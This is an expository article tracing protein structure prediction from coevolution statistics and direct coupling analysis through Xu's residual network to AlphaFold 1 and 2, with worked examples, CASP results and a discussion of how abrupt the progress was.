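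The three correlations form a matrix with ones on its diagonal, which here is the same as the covariance matrix because each variable has been scaled to have a variance of one. In the inverse of this matrix, the entry for A and C is

(r_AB × r_BC − r_AC) / D = (0.8 × 0.8 − 0.64) / 0.1296 = 0,

where r_AB is the correlation between A and B, and so on, and D is the determinant of the matrix. The entry for A and B is (0.64 × 0.8 − 0.8) / 0.1296, or about −2.22. Dividing each entry by the square root of the product of the two matching diagonal entries, and reversing its sign, gives the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains once the third position has been taken into account.

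| Pair | Correlation | Entry in the inverse matrix | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | −2.22 | 0.62 |
| B and C | 0.80 | −2.22 | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The false contact disappears and the two real ones remain. If A and C also touched, their correlation would be higher than the chain through B alone would produce. For example, a correlation of 0.75 would give a partial correlation of about 0.31.

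### The Potts model

Real positions hold one of twenty amino acids, or a gap where a sequence has no matching residue, so a single number cannot describe them. Direct coupling analysis (DCA) handles this with a Potts model, which physicists devised for materials whose particles can each be in one of several states. The model gives every possible sequence a_1, ..., a_L of length L a probability:

P(a_1, ..., a_L) = (1/Z) × exp[ Σ h_i(a_i) + Σ e_ij(a_i, a_j) ].

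The term h_i(a) is the preference of position i for amino acid a. The term e_ij(a,b) is the coupling between positions i and j, which is large and positive when a at i favours b at j. The first sum runs over all positions and the second over all pairs. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Of the many models that could reproduce the frequencies of single amino acids and of pairs seen in an alignment, this one has the maximum entropy, meaning it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those frequencies.

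Fitting the model is hard because Z is a sum over all 21^L possible sequences, or about 10^92 for a protein of 70 residues. Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, avoided this sum with an approximation from physics called mean field. In this approximation the couplings are simply

e_ij(a,b) = −(C⁻¹)_ij(a,b), where C_ij(a,b) = f_ij(a,b) − f_i(a) × f_j(b).

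This is the same calculation as in the three-position example, except that each position now has 20 rows and columns, so a protein of 100 residues needs a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix. The program inverts this matrix once and then combines the 400 couplings for each pair of positions into a single score.

A model of 100 residues has about two million couplings, while an alignment may contain only a few thousand sequences. To keep the calculation stable, Morcos and his colleagues averaged the observed frequencies with uniform ones. They also gave less weight to sequences that were nearly duplicates. A sequence with nine others more than 80 per cent identical to it, for example, got a weight of one tenth. The sum of the weights is the effective number of sequences, typically between a third and a half of the actual number.

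### From contacts to whole folds

Weigt and his co-authors first tested the approach on contacts between two proteins. Bacteria sense their surroundings with pairs of proteins, a sensor and the regulator it switches on. A typical genome encodes about ten such pairs, so about 300 genomes supplied 2,546 pairs, an unusually large alignment for the time. The computation was so slow that the group could model only 60 of the 212 positions at once. Of 32 strongly correlated pairs of positions, nine had strong direct couplings and 22 were correlated through a network of weak couplings. Morcos and colleagues report that the ten highest-scoring pairs were all true contacts.

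The mean-field version ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, so the group could test the method on 131 families, mostly bacterial, each with more than 1,000 effective sequences. On average, 84 per cent of the 20 highest-scoring residue pairs in a family were contacts, even after the group excluded pairs close together in the chain. The group defined contacts generously, counting two residues if any of their atoms came within 8 Å of each other. For the 84 per cent figure, it used whichever known structure in each family best fitted the predictions, but using all the structures gave similar results.

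DCA's advantage over mutual information was largest further down the ranked list of pairs. The median number of top pairs that could be taken from a structure before the share of true contacts fell below 70 per cent was 52 with DCA and five with mutual information. Some apparent errors were real contacts between copies of the same protein. In one protein that assembles into a ring of seven copies, three of the top 20 pairs were far apart within a single copy but within 5 Å of each other across neighbouring copies.

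At about the same time, Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011) used these contacts to build entire structures in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*. They started with an extended chain, pulled the predicted pairs together with software designed for laboratory distance measurements, and refined the result with a short physical simulation. They used no templates or fragments of known structures. A structure and its mirror image have the same internal distances, so the program discarded candidates whose helices or sheets twisted the wrong way.

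The group tried this on 15 proteins of 48 to 258 residues, with between 2,000 and 72,000 related sequences each. The top-ranked models had errors of 2.7 to 4.8 Å, usually measured over at least two thirds of the chain. The model of Ras, a signalling protein important in cancer, was within 3.5 Å over all 161 residues, about twice the length at which Rosetta could sometimes succeed. One model was clearly unsatisfactory, matching over only 47 of 108 residues. The method could not have reached atomic accuracy, since even perfectly correct contacts gave errors of about 2 Å. But half to three quarters of a contact per residue was enough, and the method could still work when 30 to 50 per cent of the contacts were wrong.

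In 2012 David Jones's group at University College London published PSICOV, which achieved similar results with a slightly different method. It also inverts a covariance matrix, as *Comparing co-evolution methods and their application to template-free protein structure prediction* explains, but it looks for an inverse in which most entries are zero. This makes sense for a protein, because each residue touches only a few others. Contact predictors are often scored on their top L/5 long-range predictions, where L is the protein's length and "long-range" means the two residues are at least 24 positions apart. When the group tested PSICOV on 150 families, at least half of these predictions were right for 118 of them.

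### Could this have worked earlier?

In 1999, ten years before Weigt's paper, Lapedes and colleagues proposed using maximum entropy to separate direct from indirect correlations in proteins. To find out when there were enough sequences for this to work, Marks and colleagues repeated their predictions for several proteins using old releases of a protein family database. With the roughly 600 sequences available in 1999, they could have modelled CheY, a bacterial protein, to within 3.3 Å. They could have modelled Ras to 4 Å in 2002 with 1,200 sequences, and RNase H only around 2008 or 2009 with 5,000 or more.

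These dates are somewhat optimistic, because the group compared about 400 candidates with the known structure and reported the best one. A predictor in 1999 would have had to choose without knowing the structure. Even so, the experiment suggests that for a few proteins the data and the main idea were both available about ten years before anyone combined them successfully. Most other proteins had too few sequences. Biologists had completed about 700 bacterial genomes in 2009 and about 1,700 by 2011, when another 8,300 were in progress.

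### Why CASP scores were slow to rise

Published tests of DCA used large families, but CASP's free modelling targets mostly came from small ones. *Accurate contact predictions using covariation techniques and machine learning* (Kosciolek and Jones, 2015) covers 40 target domains from the 2014 round (CASP11), which had a median of only about 40 effective sequences. Morcos and his co-authors had needed about 250 for good results in the two families where they tested smaller alignments.

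The best contact predictor in 2014 was MetaPSICOV, also from Jones's group. It used a small neural network to combine the output of three coevolution methods with other features of the alignment, so it could rely more on those features when sequences were scarce (Jones, Singh and colleagues, 2014, *MetaPSICOV*). At CASP11 it got 27 per cent of its top L/5 long-range predictions right, compared with about 20 per cent for the best result in 2012 (*Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*). Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*, ran the same program on the 150 families used to test PSICOV, and it scored 87 per cent on the same measure. Much of that gap probably reflects how many known relatives each protein had, so anyone who followed only CASP would have underestimated how well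 coevolution already worked on large families.

The free modelling scores therefore rose only slightly in 2014, despite a few successes such as the 256-residue protein mentioned earlier. In 2016 (CASP12) they rose sharply. The best contact precision reached 47 per cent, and the assessors thought that better coevolution methods, machine learning and larger sequence databases were the most likely causes. Groups were also feeding the predicted contacts into Rosetta and I-TASSER. The contacts specified which parts of the chain to bring together, so the programs depended less on faulty energy functions. The 2016 rise attracted almost no press coverage, although AlQuraishi estimates in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the best group's average GDT_TS rose about as much from 2014 to 2016 as it did from 2016 to 2018, when DeepMind won.

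### Xu's residual network

The largest improvement in contact prediction during these years came from Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Other groups had tried deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations, but those networks did no better than MetaPSICOV. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, one reason is that the networks predicted whether two residues were in contact from only a small window of the sequence around them.

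Xu's group treated the problem as image labelling. A contact map is a square grid with one row and one column for each residue, and a cell is marked if the two residues touch. Contacts in real proteins form patterns on this grid. For example, when two strands of a sheet run side by side in opposite directions, their contacts form a diagonal line. If coevolution analysis detects most of the contacts on such a line but misses two, a program can use the pattern to fill them in. It can also reject an isolated predicted contact that fits no pattern.

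The group built the program from residual networks, which had won several computer vision contests in 2015. In a residual network, each group of layers adds its output to its input, which makes it practical to train networks with dozens of layers. Each layer combines information from neighbouring cells, so after many layers a prediction can draw on a large part of the map. The program processed the features of the single sequence, combined them with the coevolution scores for every pair, and then gave the probability of contact for all pairs at once.

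It learned from only 6,767 proteins with known structures, but each provided many training examples. A protein of 200 residues contains 19,900 pairs, and its structure shows whether each pair touches. The pairs within a protein are far from independent, but the same patterns recur in many proteins. Training required both the PDB, which supplied the labels, and the sequence databases, which supplied the coevolution scores.

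Wang, Xu and colleagues tested the network on 579 proteins: 105 CASP11 targets, 76 hard targets from CAMEO (a weekly automated test similar to CASP), and 398 membrane proteins. They compared it with CCMpred, as an example of a method that uses coevolution statistics alone. TM-score, like GDT_TS, measures how well a model matches the whole structure, but on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.6 almost always means a correct fold.

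| Program | Top L long-range predictions correct | Top L/10 correct | Correct folds out of 579 (TM-score above 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's network | 47% | 77% | 203 |
| MetaPSICOV | 30% | 59% | 79 |
| CCMpred | 21% | 47% | 62 |

The count of correct folds uses the best of five models for each protein. The group built the models from the contacts with simple software and no force field, so better contacts account for nearly all of the difference. couteiral notes that some researchers attribute most of the decade's gains in contact prediction to the growth of sequence databases. Database growth cannot explain much of this result, because the group ran all three programs on the same proteins at about the same time.

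The network helped most where coevolution alone was weakest. For the 219 proteins with 500 or fewer effective sequences, its models had average TM-scores of 0.37 to 0.43 on the three test sets, compared with 0.21 to 0.24 for CCMpred. Those averages are still below 0.5, roughly the minimum for a correct fold, so the typical model of a protein with few relatives was still wrong. The network also did much better than CCMpred on proteins with more than 8,000 effective sequences, where the pairwise statistics should already have been good. This suggests that it had learned something about how contacts fit together and was not just cleaning up noisy data.

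The network is unlikely to have copied the membrane proteins' structures from its training set, because few of the training proteins resembled them. When the group used the training proteins as templates, only 10 of the 398 models had a TM-score above 0.5, compared with 208 models built from the network's predicted contacts. The group also entered CAMEO in September 2016, predicting structures before their release. Over two months it got TM-scores above 0.5 for 28 of 41 hard targets. In one case the program correctly folded a human protein of 217 residues with only about 65 effective sequences. The PDB contained a relative with 35 per cent of its residues identical, but its different shape would have made it a misleading template.

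An early version of the network also scored highest for contact prediction on free modelling targets at CASP12, by a measure that combines the share of predicted contacts that are correct with the share of true contacts found. Most of the models were still rough by laboratory standards. Those for five CAMEO targets with new folds had errors of about 4 to 8 Å, making them accurate enough to identify a fold but usually not to design a drug.

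### The comparison with ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that was used for an annual image recognition contest. In 2012 a deep neural network beat the conventional programs by a wide margin, and within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to deep learning. Many people called AlphaFold 2's 2020 results the ImageNet moment for proteins. AlQuraishi disagrees in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, arguing that the ImageNet result mattered because it first showed that deep learning could outperform the established methods, even though many improvements were still to come. In his view, the closest equivalent for proteins is Xu's paper, "which demonstrated the first real impact of deep learning on protein structure prediction". He thinks AlphaFold 2 was more like reaching the image recognition accuracy of 2020 in 2012.

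couteiral gives Xu's work less weight. Networks of that period took in coevolution scores that other programs had already calculated, whereas what people now call deep learning would let the network decide for itself what to extract from the alignment. The difference is real, because the ImageNet winner worked directly from pixels. A Potts model reduces an alignment of thousands of sequences to statistics about pairs, and a network that sees only those statistics cannot recover patterns involving three or more positions at once. But AlQuraishi's comparison concerns when deep learning first clearly beat the alternatives, and on that point the results support him.

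Xu's program also discarded information in its output, because it predicted only whether two residues were within 8 Å of each other. It classified a pair 9 Å apart and a pair 40 Å apart the same way, as "no contact". By 2018 Xu's group and DeepMind had begun, apparently independently, to predict the actual distances.

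## How did AlphaFold reach near-experimental accuracy?

DeepMind reached near-experimental accuracy in two steps, with two very different programs. The AlphaFold of 2018, now usually called AlphaFold 1, improved on methods that Xu's group and others were already using, and it got the broad shape of many hard targets right. AlphaFold 2, which competed in 2020, was a new design that predicted the positions of the atoms directly from the sequence alignment.

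### AlphaFold 1

AlphaFold 1 followed the same plan as Xu's contact predictor, but its residual network was much deeper. According to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*, the network had 220 blocks of layers and 21 million adjustable parameters, and it was trained on roughly 29,000 proteins, about four times as many as Xu's 2016 network.

AlphaFold 1's main change was to divide the possible distances between two residues into narrow ranges and give a probability for each range, instead of giving only the probability that the residues touched. The version that DeepMind's Andrew Senior presented at the CASP13 conference (Senior, in *Deep Learning for de novo structure modelling*) had 40 outputs per pair of residues.

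The program then turned these probabilities into energies. In physics, a low-energy state is more probable than a high-energy one, so it is possible to work backwards from a probability to an energy. For residues i and j at a distance d, the energy was essentially

V_ij(d) = −ln [ P_ij(d) / P_ref(d) ],

where P_ij(d) is the probability that the network predicted for this pair, and P_ref(d) is the probability of that distance for residue pairs in general. Suppose the network gives a 40 per cent chance that two residues are between 6 and 6.5 Å apart, and the reference figure is 2 per cent. The energy at that distance is −ln 20, or about −3. If the network gives only 0.1 per cent, the energy is about +3. The program joined these values into a smooth curve for each pair and added up the curves. It also included predictions of how the backbone twists at each residue, and terms from Rosetta that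 stop atoms from overlapping. *Deep Learning in Proteomics* notes that leaving out the reference or some of the other terms made only a slight difference, so the predicted distances did most of the work.

The result was an energy formula for this one protein. The program used the formula's slope to calculate how a small twist at each link would change the energy. It then twisted every link slightly in the direction that lowered the energy and repeated this until the energy stopped falling, a procedure called gradient descent. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019) reports that DeepMind first tried more complicated methods, including assembling fragments as Rosetta does, and discovered halfway through the 2018 round that plain gradient descent was accurate enough. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues, explains that all three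 methods DeepMind used in that round relied on the predicted distances.

Gradient descent would soon get stuck on a rough energy landscape, but AlQuraishi describes AlphaFold 1's as very smooth, with its lowest point close to the average native fold of the protein's family. AlphaFold 1 made a new potential for each protein, whereas Rosetta's energy function has to work for all of them. However, AlphaFold 1's potential depended on the MSA, so it was poor for proteins with few relatives and of limited use for studying a single mutation.

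CASP's assessors rank groups by their total z-score over all targets. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a group's model beats the average for that target. In 2018, DeepMind totalled 52.8 on free modelling targets and the second-placed group 36.6, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. When targets with only remote relatives in the PDB are included, the totals are 68.3 and 48.2. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* reports that DeepMind produced high-accuracy structures for 24 of the 43 free modelling domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit). But Yang Zhang's group, which develops I-TASSER, came first on template-based targets. The best models of the hardest targets typically scored a little above 60 out of 100 on GDT, CASP's main accuracy measure, which usually means a correct fold with many of the details wrong.

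Xu's group had reached the central idea independently, but its program RaptorX used only the mean and variance of each predicted distribution, to set upper and lower limits on the distance. DMPfold, another program in the 2018 round, also predicted distances, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*. In 2012, Xu and a colleague had already published an energy function made for a single protein. DeepMind's contributions were to use the whole distribution, learn the reference from data, and train a far deeper network. Moult and colleagues say that DeepMind's 2018 methods built directly on ideas from the CASP community. David Jones, whose group wrote PSICOV and MetaPSICOV, co-authored DeepMind's account of the program, *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020).

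### What goes into AlphaFold 2

Like Xu's network, AlphaFold 1 took statistics calculated from the MSA as input, not the MSA itself. It also predicted each distance separately, so the distances did not have to be consistent with a single 3D shape. For the 2020 round, DeepMind built a network that takes in the MSA itself and outputs the coordinates of every atom except the hydrogens. The network is trained end to end, meaning that all its parameters are adjusted together to reduce the error in the final structure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes it in full.

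ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, was one of the hardest targets in the 2020 round. It had 106 residues and no detectable relative in the PDB, and it varies a great deal between related viruses. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind's first search found only 19 sequences for the MSA, and that a further search increased this to 24.

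The network uses two tables. The MSA table has the same rows and columns as the alignment, so for ORF8 it is 24 sequences by 106 residues. The pair table has a row and a column for each residue, or 11,236 cells for ORF8, and each cell describes the relation between two residues. Every cell in both tables holds a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. If the PDB contains a template, the program adds it as an input.

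### The Evoformer

The main part of the network, the Evoformer, is a stack of 48 blocks that repeatedly update both tables. Many of the updates use attention, a technique that had already succeeded in language processing. The network uses the cells' contents to calculate how relevant each cell in a row or column is to the others, then updates each cell with a mix of the others, weighted by relevance. Attention can link any two residues directly, however far apart they are in the chain, whereas the residual networks of 2016 and 2018 combined each cell with others at fixed positions around it.

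Each block passes information from the MSA table to the pair table. For residues i and j, it multiplies the entries in columns i and j for each sequence and adds up the products. If the entries recorded only which amino acid was present, this would give the pair frequencies that direct coupling analysis starts from. In AlphaFold 2, the entries can contain any information computed by earlier blocks. The pair table then influences the attention weights in the MSA table. An early estimate of which residues touch can therefore change how the network processes the alignment, which can in turn improve the estimate.

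During training, the program hid or altered random entries in the multiple sequence alignment, and the network had to restore them. To do this well, it had to learn which positions depend on each other and how the sequences are related by descent. DeepMind did not build in any particular measure of coevolution.

Other updates make the pair table consistent with a single shape. Distances in space must satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from A to C cannot be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 Å apart. A table that puts them 20 Å apart does not describe any possible protein, even if each entry looks plausible by itself. The Evoformer therefore updates the cell for each pair of residues using the two cells that link them to a third residue. In simplified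 form, one of these triangle updates is

new z_ij = z_ij + Σ_k a_ik × b_jk,

where z_ij is the content of the cell for residues i and j, a_ik and b_jk are numbers calculated from the cells for the other two sides of the triangle, and the sum runs over every third residue k. Another kind of triangle update does a similar job with attention. These updates do not force the distances to be consistent, but they make consistency easy for the network to learn. They may also help with the false contacts described earlier, because they let the network compare the evidence for a link between A and C with the evidence for a chain through B.

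### From the tables to a structure

The structure module, the last main part of the network, builds the model from the pair table and ORF8's own row of the MSA table. It treats each residue as a rigid triangle of three backbone atoms, with a position and an orientation. All 106 triangles start at the same point and face the same way, and the module then moves and turns them in several rounds.

Nothing connects neighbouring triangles at this stage, so Jumper and colleagues call them a "residue gas". If the chain were kept intact, correcting one bend would move everything beyond it. Because the triangles are free, the module can correct all parts of the protein at once and close the gaps later. The module also uses a form of attention that depends on positions in space but gives the same result however the whole protein is turned, so the network does not have to learn that a rotated protein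 is the same protein. Finally, a small network predicts the angles of the side groups.

AlphaFold 2 uses a conventional force field only after the network has finished, to remove small clashes and distorted bonds. This does not improve the GDT_TS score. The CASP organisers introduced a category for refining models in 2008 because they thought atomic accuracy would require physics, and Moult and colleagues now say this assumption seems to have been incorrect. AlphaFold 2 forms hydrogen bonds without any energy term for them. In one 2020 target, it correctly placed the side chains around a zinc ion, although it does not represent the ion.

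To train the network, DeepMind needed a way to measure the error of a whole structure. Its measure, frame-aligned point error (FAPE), lays the predicted structure over the true one many times, each time matching the position and orientation of a different residue exactly. It then measures how far every atom is from its true position:

FAPE = average over all k and i of min(c, d_ik),

where d_ik is the error in the position of atom i when residue k is matched, and c is a cap that stops badly misplaced atoms from dominating the result. Suppose a protein has two domains of equal size, each predicted perfectly but set at the wrong angle to the other. Half of the errors are still zero, because each domain is right relative to its own residues. FAPE can also tell a structure from its mirror image, so AlphaFold 2 does not need a separate filter like the one Marks and colleagues used.

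The program then feeds its output back through the network, which DeepMind calls recycling. It runs the 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192 block passes. To see how the predicted structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules that convert the tables into a structure after each block. For LmrP, a transport protein with more than 5,000 sequences in its MSA, the network found the shape of both domains within the first few blocks. For ORF8, the predicted shape changed several times, and the network needed nearly its full depth. DeepMind's best model of ORF8 scored 87, although the team had used an experimental variant of the network for some of its ORF8 submissions.

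### Learning from its own predictions

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on PDB structures released up to the end of April 2018. These alone were enough to reach high accuracy, but DeepMind improved the result with self-distillation. It used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of the examples from these predictions and one quarter from the PDB.

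A network can learn from predictions like these because its task is harder than the old network's. The old network predicted each structure from a full MSA, while the new one has to predict the same structure from only part of the MSA, and often only part of the protein. This let DeepMind train on sequences whose structures nobody had measured. The new network could also learn the old one's mistakes, so the method depends on a confidence score good enough to filter most of them out.

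### How reliable is the confidence score?

AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This score predicts the residue's lDDT, which measures local accuracy without superposing the predicted and true structures. To calculate lDDT, a program takes the true distances between the residue and others within 15 Å, finds the percentages that the predicted structure reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four. The true structure is available during training, so the network can learn to predict its own lDDT.

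Jumper and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores for 10,795 protein chains released after the training set ended. The best-fitting line was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17,

so a chain with a pLDDT of 80 had a true score of about 79 on average. This is very good calibration. Individual chains varied more, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two scores, which means that confidence accounted for a little under 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

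DeepMind's first attempts at nine parts of a large viral enzyme in the 2020 round show that the confidence score is useful but limited. The two parts with the lowest confidence, 37.5 and 54.7, were also the least accurate, with GDT_TS scores of 16.6 and 44.0. But another part had a confidence of 79.7 and scored only 62.1. GDT_TS and lDDT are different measures, so the numbers should agree only roughly. Low confidence can also mean that part of a protein has no fixed shape, in which case the prediction has not really failed. Some proteins have more than one shape, so even a high-confidence model may not match the one in the experiment. Jumper and colleagues also warn that repeatedly trying new variations until pLDDT goes up makes it a less reliable guide.

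Independent programs for judging models were much worse at recognising AlphaFold's success. In 2020 the CASP community jointly modelled ten coronavirus proteins of unknown structure and used many such programs to choose the best models. Experimenters later solved two of the structures, and AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate. Moult and colleagues report that only one program had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one target. They suggest that AlphaFold's models were so different from the others that any method looking for agreement between models would have given them low scores. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* reports that AlphaFold's own network ranked other groups' models from the 2020 CASP round better than any of the judging programs entered that year.

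### The results in 2020

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 over 92 domains. It scored above 90 on 58 of them and above 70 on 87. The second-placed group was far behind on every measure that Jumper and colleagues report:

| Measure in the 2020 round | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of z-scores | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| Median error, backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

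The errors leave out the worst-placed 5 per cent of residues. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

For free modelling targets, Moult and colleagues report that about 30 per cent of the best models scored above 90 and 75 per cent scored at least 80. DeepMind produced nearly all of these models, since another group had the better model for only four targets in the whole round. The organisers' trend line falls from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest. Most of the hardest targets had lower-quality experimental data, which may explain some of this drop.

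Only five domains scored below 70. The organisers discuss the three worst targets. Two were proteins measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method for inferring distances between atoms in solution. For one of them, other researchers reanalysed the NMR data and found that AlphaFold's model fitted it better than the experimenters' structure did. The model scored 89 against the corrected structure. The other NMR protein moves between shapes, and AlphaFold may have predicted one of the less common ones. The third target was part of a bacterial flagellum, where dozens of copies of the protein wrap around each other. Nobody had told the participants how the copies fit together, and AlphaFold put a long sheet at the wrong angle.

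DeepMind entered the category that allows human judgement, but its team intervened on only a few models. The changes to three proteins raised the average score by 1.14 points, with most of the benefit coming from ORF8 and the viral enzyme, which has 2,180 residues. The network had trained on pieces of 256 residues, and it left parts of this longer chain unfolded. During the round, the team found that further training on pieces of 384 residues fixed the problem. Compared with a rerun of every target on the final automatic version, the manual changes added only 0.01 points.

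AlphaFold was also accurate outside CASP. Among 3,144 newer protein chains with no close template in the training set, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This is higher than the CASP figure, even though *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a newly solved protein is on average easier to predict than a CASP target. The error is probably higher partly because it was measured on whole chains, so it includes errors in how the domains fit together.

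AlphaFold 2 also needed far fewer related sequences than earlier methods. Xu's 2016 network usually failed to find the right fold for proteins with fewer than 500. AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially only when the MSA had fewer than about 30 effective sequences, and having more than about 100 made little difference. Jumper and colleagues think the network uses the MSA to find the rough shape and can then refine the details without it.

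### One idea or many?

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Jumper and colleagues removed or replaced components, retrained the network and compared the results on the CASP domains and 2,261 recent chains with little or no template coverage. They conclude that many mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. Recycling and self-distillation each improved it markedly. A network with only one of the two kinds of triangle update could still produce highly accurate structures, although having both was better. Running the network several times on different samples of the MSA, as the team did during CASP, added almost nothing.

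A component can look unimportant in a test like this simply because another one does a similar job. The team's experiments with sequence databases are a good example. It predicted the CASP targets again without one or both of its two large metagenomic collections:

| Collections removed | Change in average GDT |
|---|---|
| BFD | −0.4 |
| MGnify | −0.7 |
| Both | −6.1 |

Either collection could nearly make up for the loss of the other. Accuracy on most targets hardly changed even when both were missing, but on a few it fell by more than 20 points. Parts of the network could also make up for one another, so a small loss from removing one component does not prove that the idea behind it was unimportant.

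Later work shows that AlphaFold's design was not the only one possible. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Apple has released SimpleFold, a structure predictor with a simpler architecture that does not use MSAs. This does not show that a simpler network would have been enough in 2020.

### Why did a company get there first?

The final training run was not especially large, using 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for neural networks, for about a week, plus four more days of fine-tuning. The complete system needed several such runs, because DeepMind combined five trained models and had to train another network first to produce the self-distillation data. Development must have taken many more runs. Moult and colleagues say it is unclear whether an ordinary academic group could have obtained the necessary computing.

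The team was large by academic standards. The main paper has 34 authors, all but one of them at DeepMind, and the team's CASP paper lists 19 equal contributors. The team also worked quickly, replacing AlphaFold 1 with a completely different model in the about 17 months between the CASP13 conference in December 2018 and the start of the 2020 round.

Academic groups caught up fairly quickly after each of DeepMind's successes. By 2020 several had overtaken AlphaFold 1, even though DeepMind had not released its code when the 2018 round ended. In July 2021, on the day DeepMind's main paper appeared, Baker's group published RoseTTAFold, which processes the sequence, the distances and the coordinates in three connected tracks. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy approaching DeepMind's in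 the 2020 round. For most of the project, the group had only an outline of AlphaFold 2 from DeepMind's conference talk. This suggests that the ideas were the hardest thing to obtain, and that a university group could do most of the rest. But Baker's group also knew that the problem could be solved and roughly how, so it could avoid many of the dead ends that DeepMind must have explored.

OpenFold, an open-source project, set out to reproduce AlphaFold 2. *OpenProteinSet* describes a training run on 44 A100 graphics processors. On 90 domains from the 2022 round, OpenFold's average GDT_TS was 73.8 and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6, and OpenFold did at least as well on half of them. These scores are not comparable with the 92.4 of 2020, because the test used a single model for each program and a different set of targets. The close match shows that DeepMind's published description contained what was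 needed to reproduce the result. But the reproduction was not fully independent, because the OpenFold team used DeepMind's trained network to produce its self-distillation data. The team considered training everything from scratch too expensive, so compute was still an obstacle for an academic project even after the ideas had been published.

Moult and colleagues put more weight on expertise and organisation. They think DeepMind's knowledge of deep learning was unmatched, and that the other CASP groups together probably had far more people and computing power but divided them among many small competing teams. DeepMind's team ran its program more like a commercial software product. It tested the components separately and checked the accuracy of the whole system every day, so it could quickly spot a change that made the predictions worse. Small academic groups, especially in the United States,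 usually get funding for separate projects, and the organisers want funders to reconsider this. They may well be right, but the evidence does not show how much organisation and expertise each contributed, because the best-organised team also knew the most about deep learning.

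## How abrupt was the advance, and who expected it?

AlphaFold 2 looks like a very sudden advance compared with the ten years before 2012, when scores were flat. It looks much less sudden compared with the six years just before it, since scores on the hardest targets were already rising quickly when DeepMind first competed in 2018. The 2020 result still surprised people who had followed that rise closely, including AlQuraishi, who had charted it.

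### Scores on the hardest targets

A chart in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), adapted from one by DeepMind, shows the best team's median GDT_TS on free modelling targets in every round from 2006 to 2020. The chart has no printed values, so Our World in Data (2022) used a digitising tool to extract its version of the series from the image. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives scores of about 40 in 2016, under 60 in 2018 and 87.0 in 2020. It describes the 2016 and 2018 figures only as the best scores, but they appear to come from DeepMind's chart.

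CASP instead averages the scores of the best model that any group submitted for each free modelling target. That average was 52.9 in 2016 and 65.7 in 2018. For 2020, the nearest equivalent is the organisers' trend line, which ends at about 85 for the most difficult targets. AlQuraishi's chart of the best group's mean shows the direction of change in the earlier rounds.

| Round | Best group's median | Mean of the best models from all groups | Best group's mean, in AlQuraishi's chart |
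|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | – | – | Flat |
| 2008 | – | – | Flat |
| 2010 | – | – | Flat |
| 2012 | – | – | Flat |
| 2014 | – | – | Slight rise |
| 2016 | About 40 | 52.9 | Large rise |
| 2018 | Under 60 | 65.7 | Rise about equal to that of 2016 |
| 2020 | 87.0 | About 85 (trend line) | – |

In 2016, the best group's median (first column) is about 13 points below the best-model average (second column), so mixing the columns would misstate the change from one contest to the next. The gap exists partly because several groups shared the best models that year, and the second column counts the best model for each target, whichever group made it. According to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlphaFold 1 had the best model for a third of the targets in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 had it for 88 of 97 in 2020. The best group's median rose by about 47 points in four years, while the best-model average rose by only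 about 32. Some of the median's rise therefore comes from one group producing most of the best models, which had previously come from several groups.

AlphaFold 2's better-known median of 92.4 covers all targets, including those with templates. Comparing it with the 2018 figure for the hardest targets overstates the advance by about 5 points. However, the organisers found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, so the table may slightly understate the improvement.

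### How many years of progress was each step?

One way to measure how abrupt a step was is to compare it with the rate of progress before it:

years of progress = size of the step in points / earlier rate in points per year.

If a field makes ten years' progress in two years, judged by its earlier rate, it ends up eight years ahead of its trend. That figure depends heavily on the years chosen to calculate the earlier rate.

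With the decade before 2012 as the baseline, the rate is about zero and the formula gives no finite answer. But a rough calculation suggests that progress slower than about 0.9 points a year could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose each round had 15 free modelling targets, and the scores of individual targets had a standard deviation of 15 points. The average for a round would then have a standard error of 15/√15, or about 3.9 points, and a straight line fitted through six such rounds would have a slope uncertain by about 0.9 points a year in either direction.

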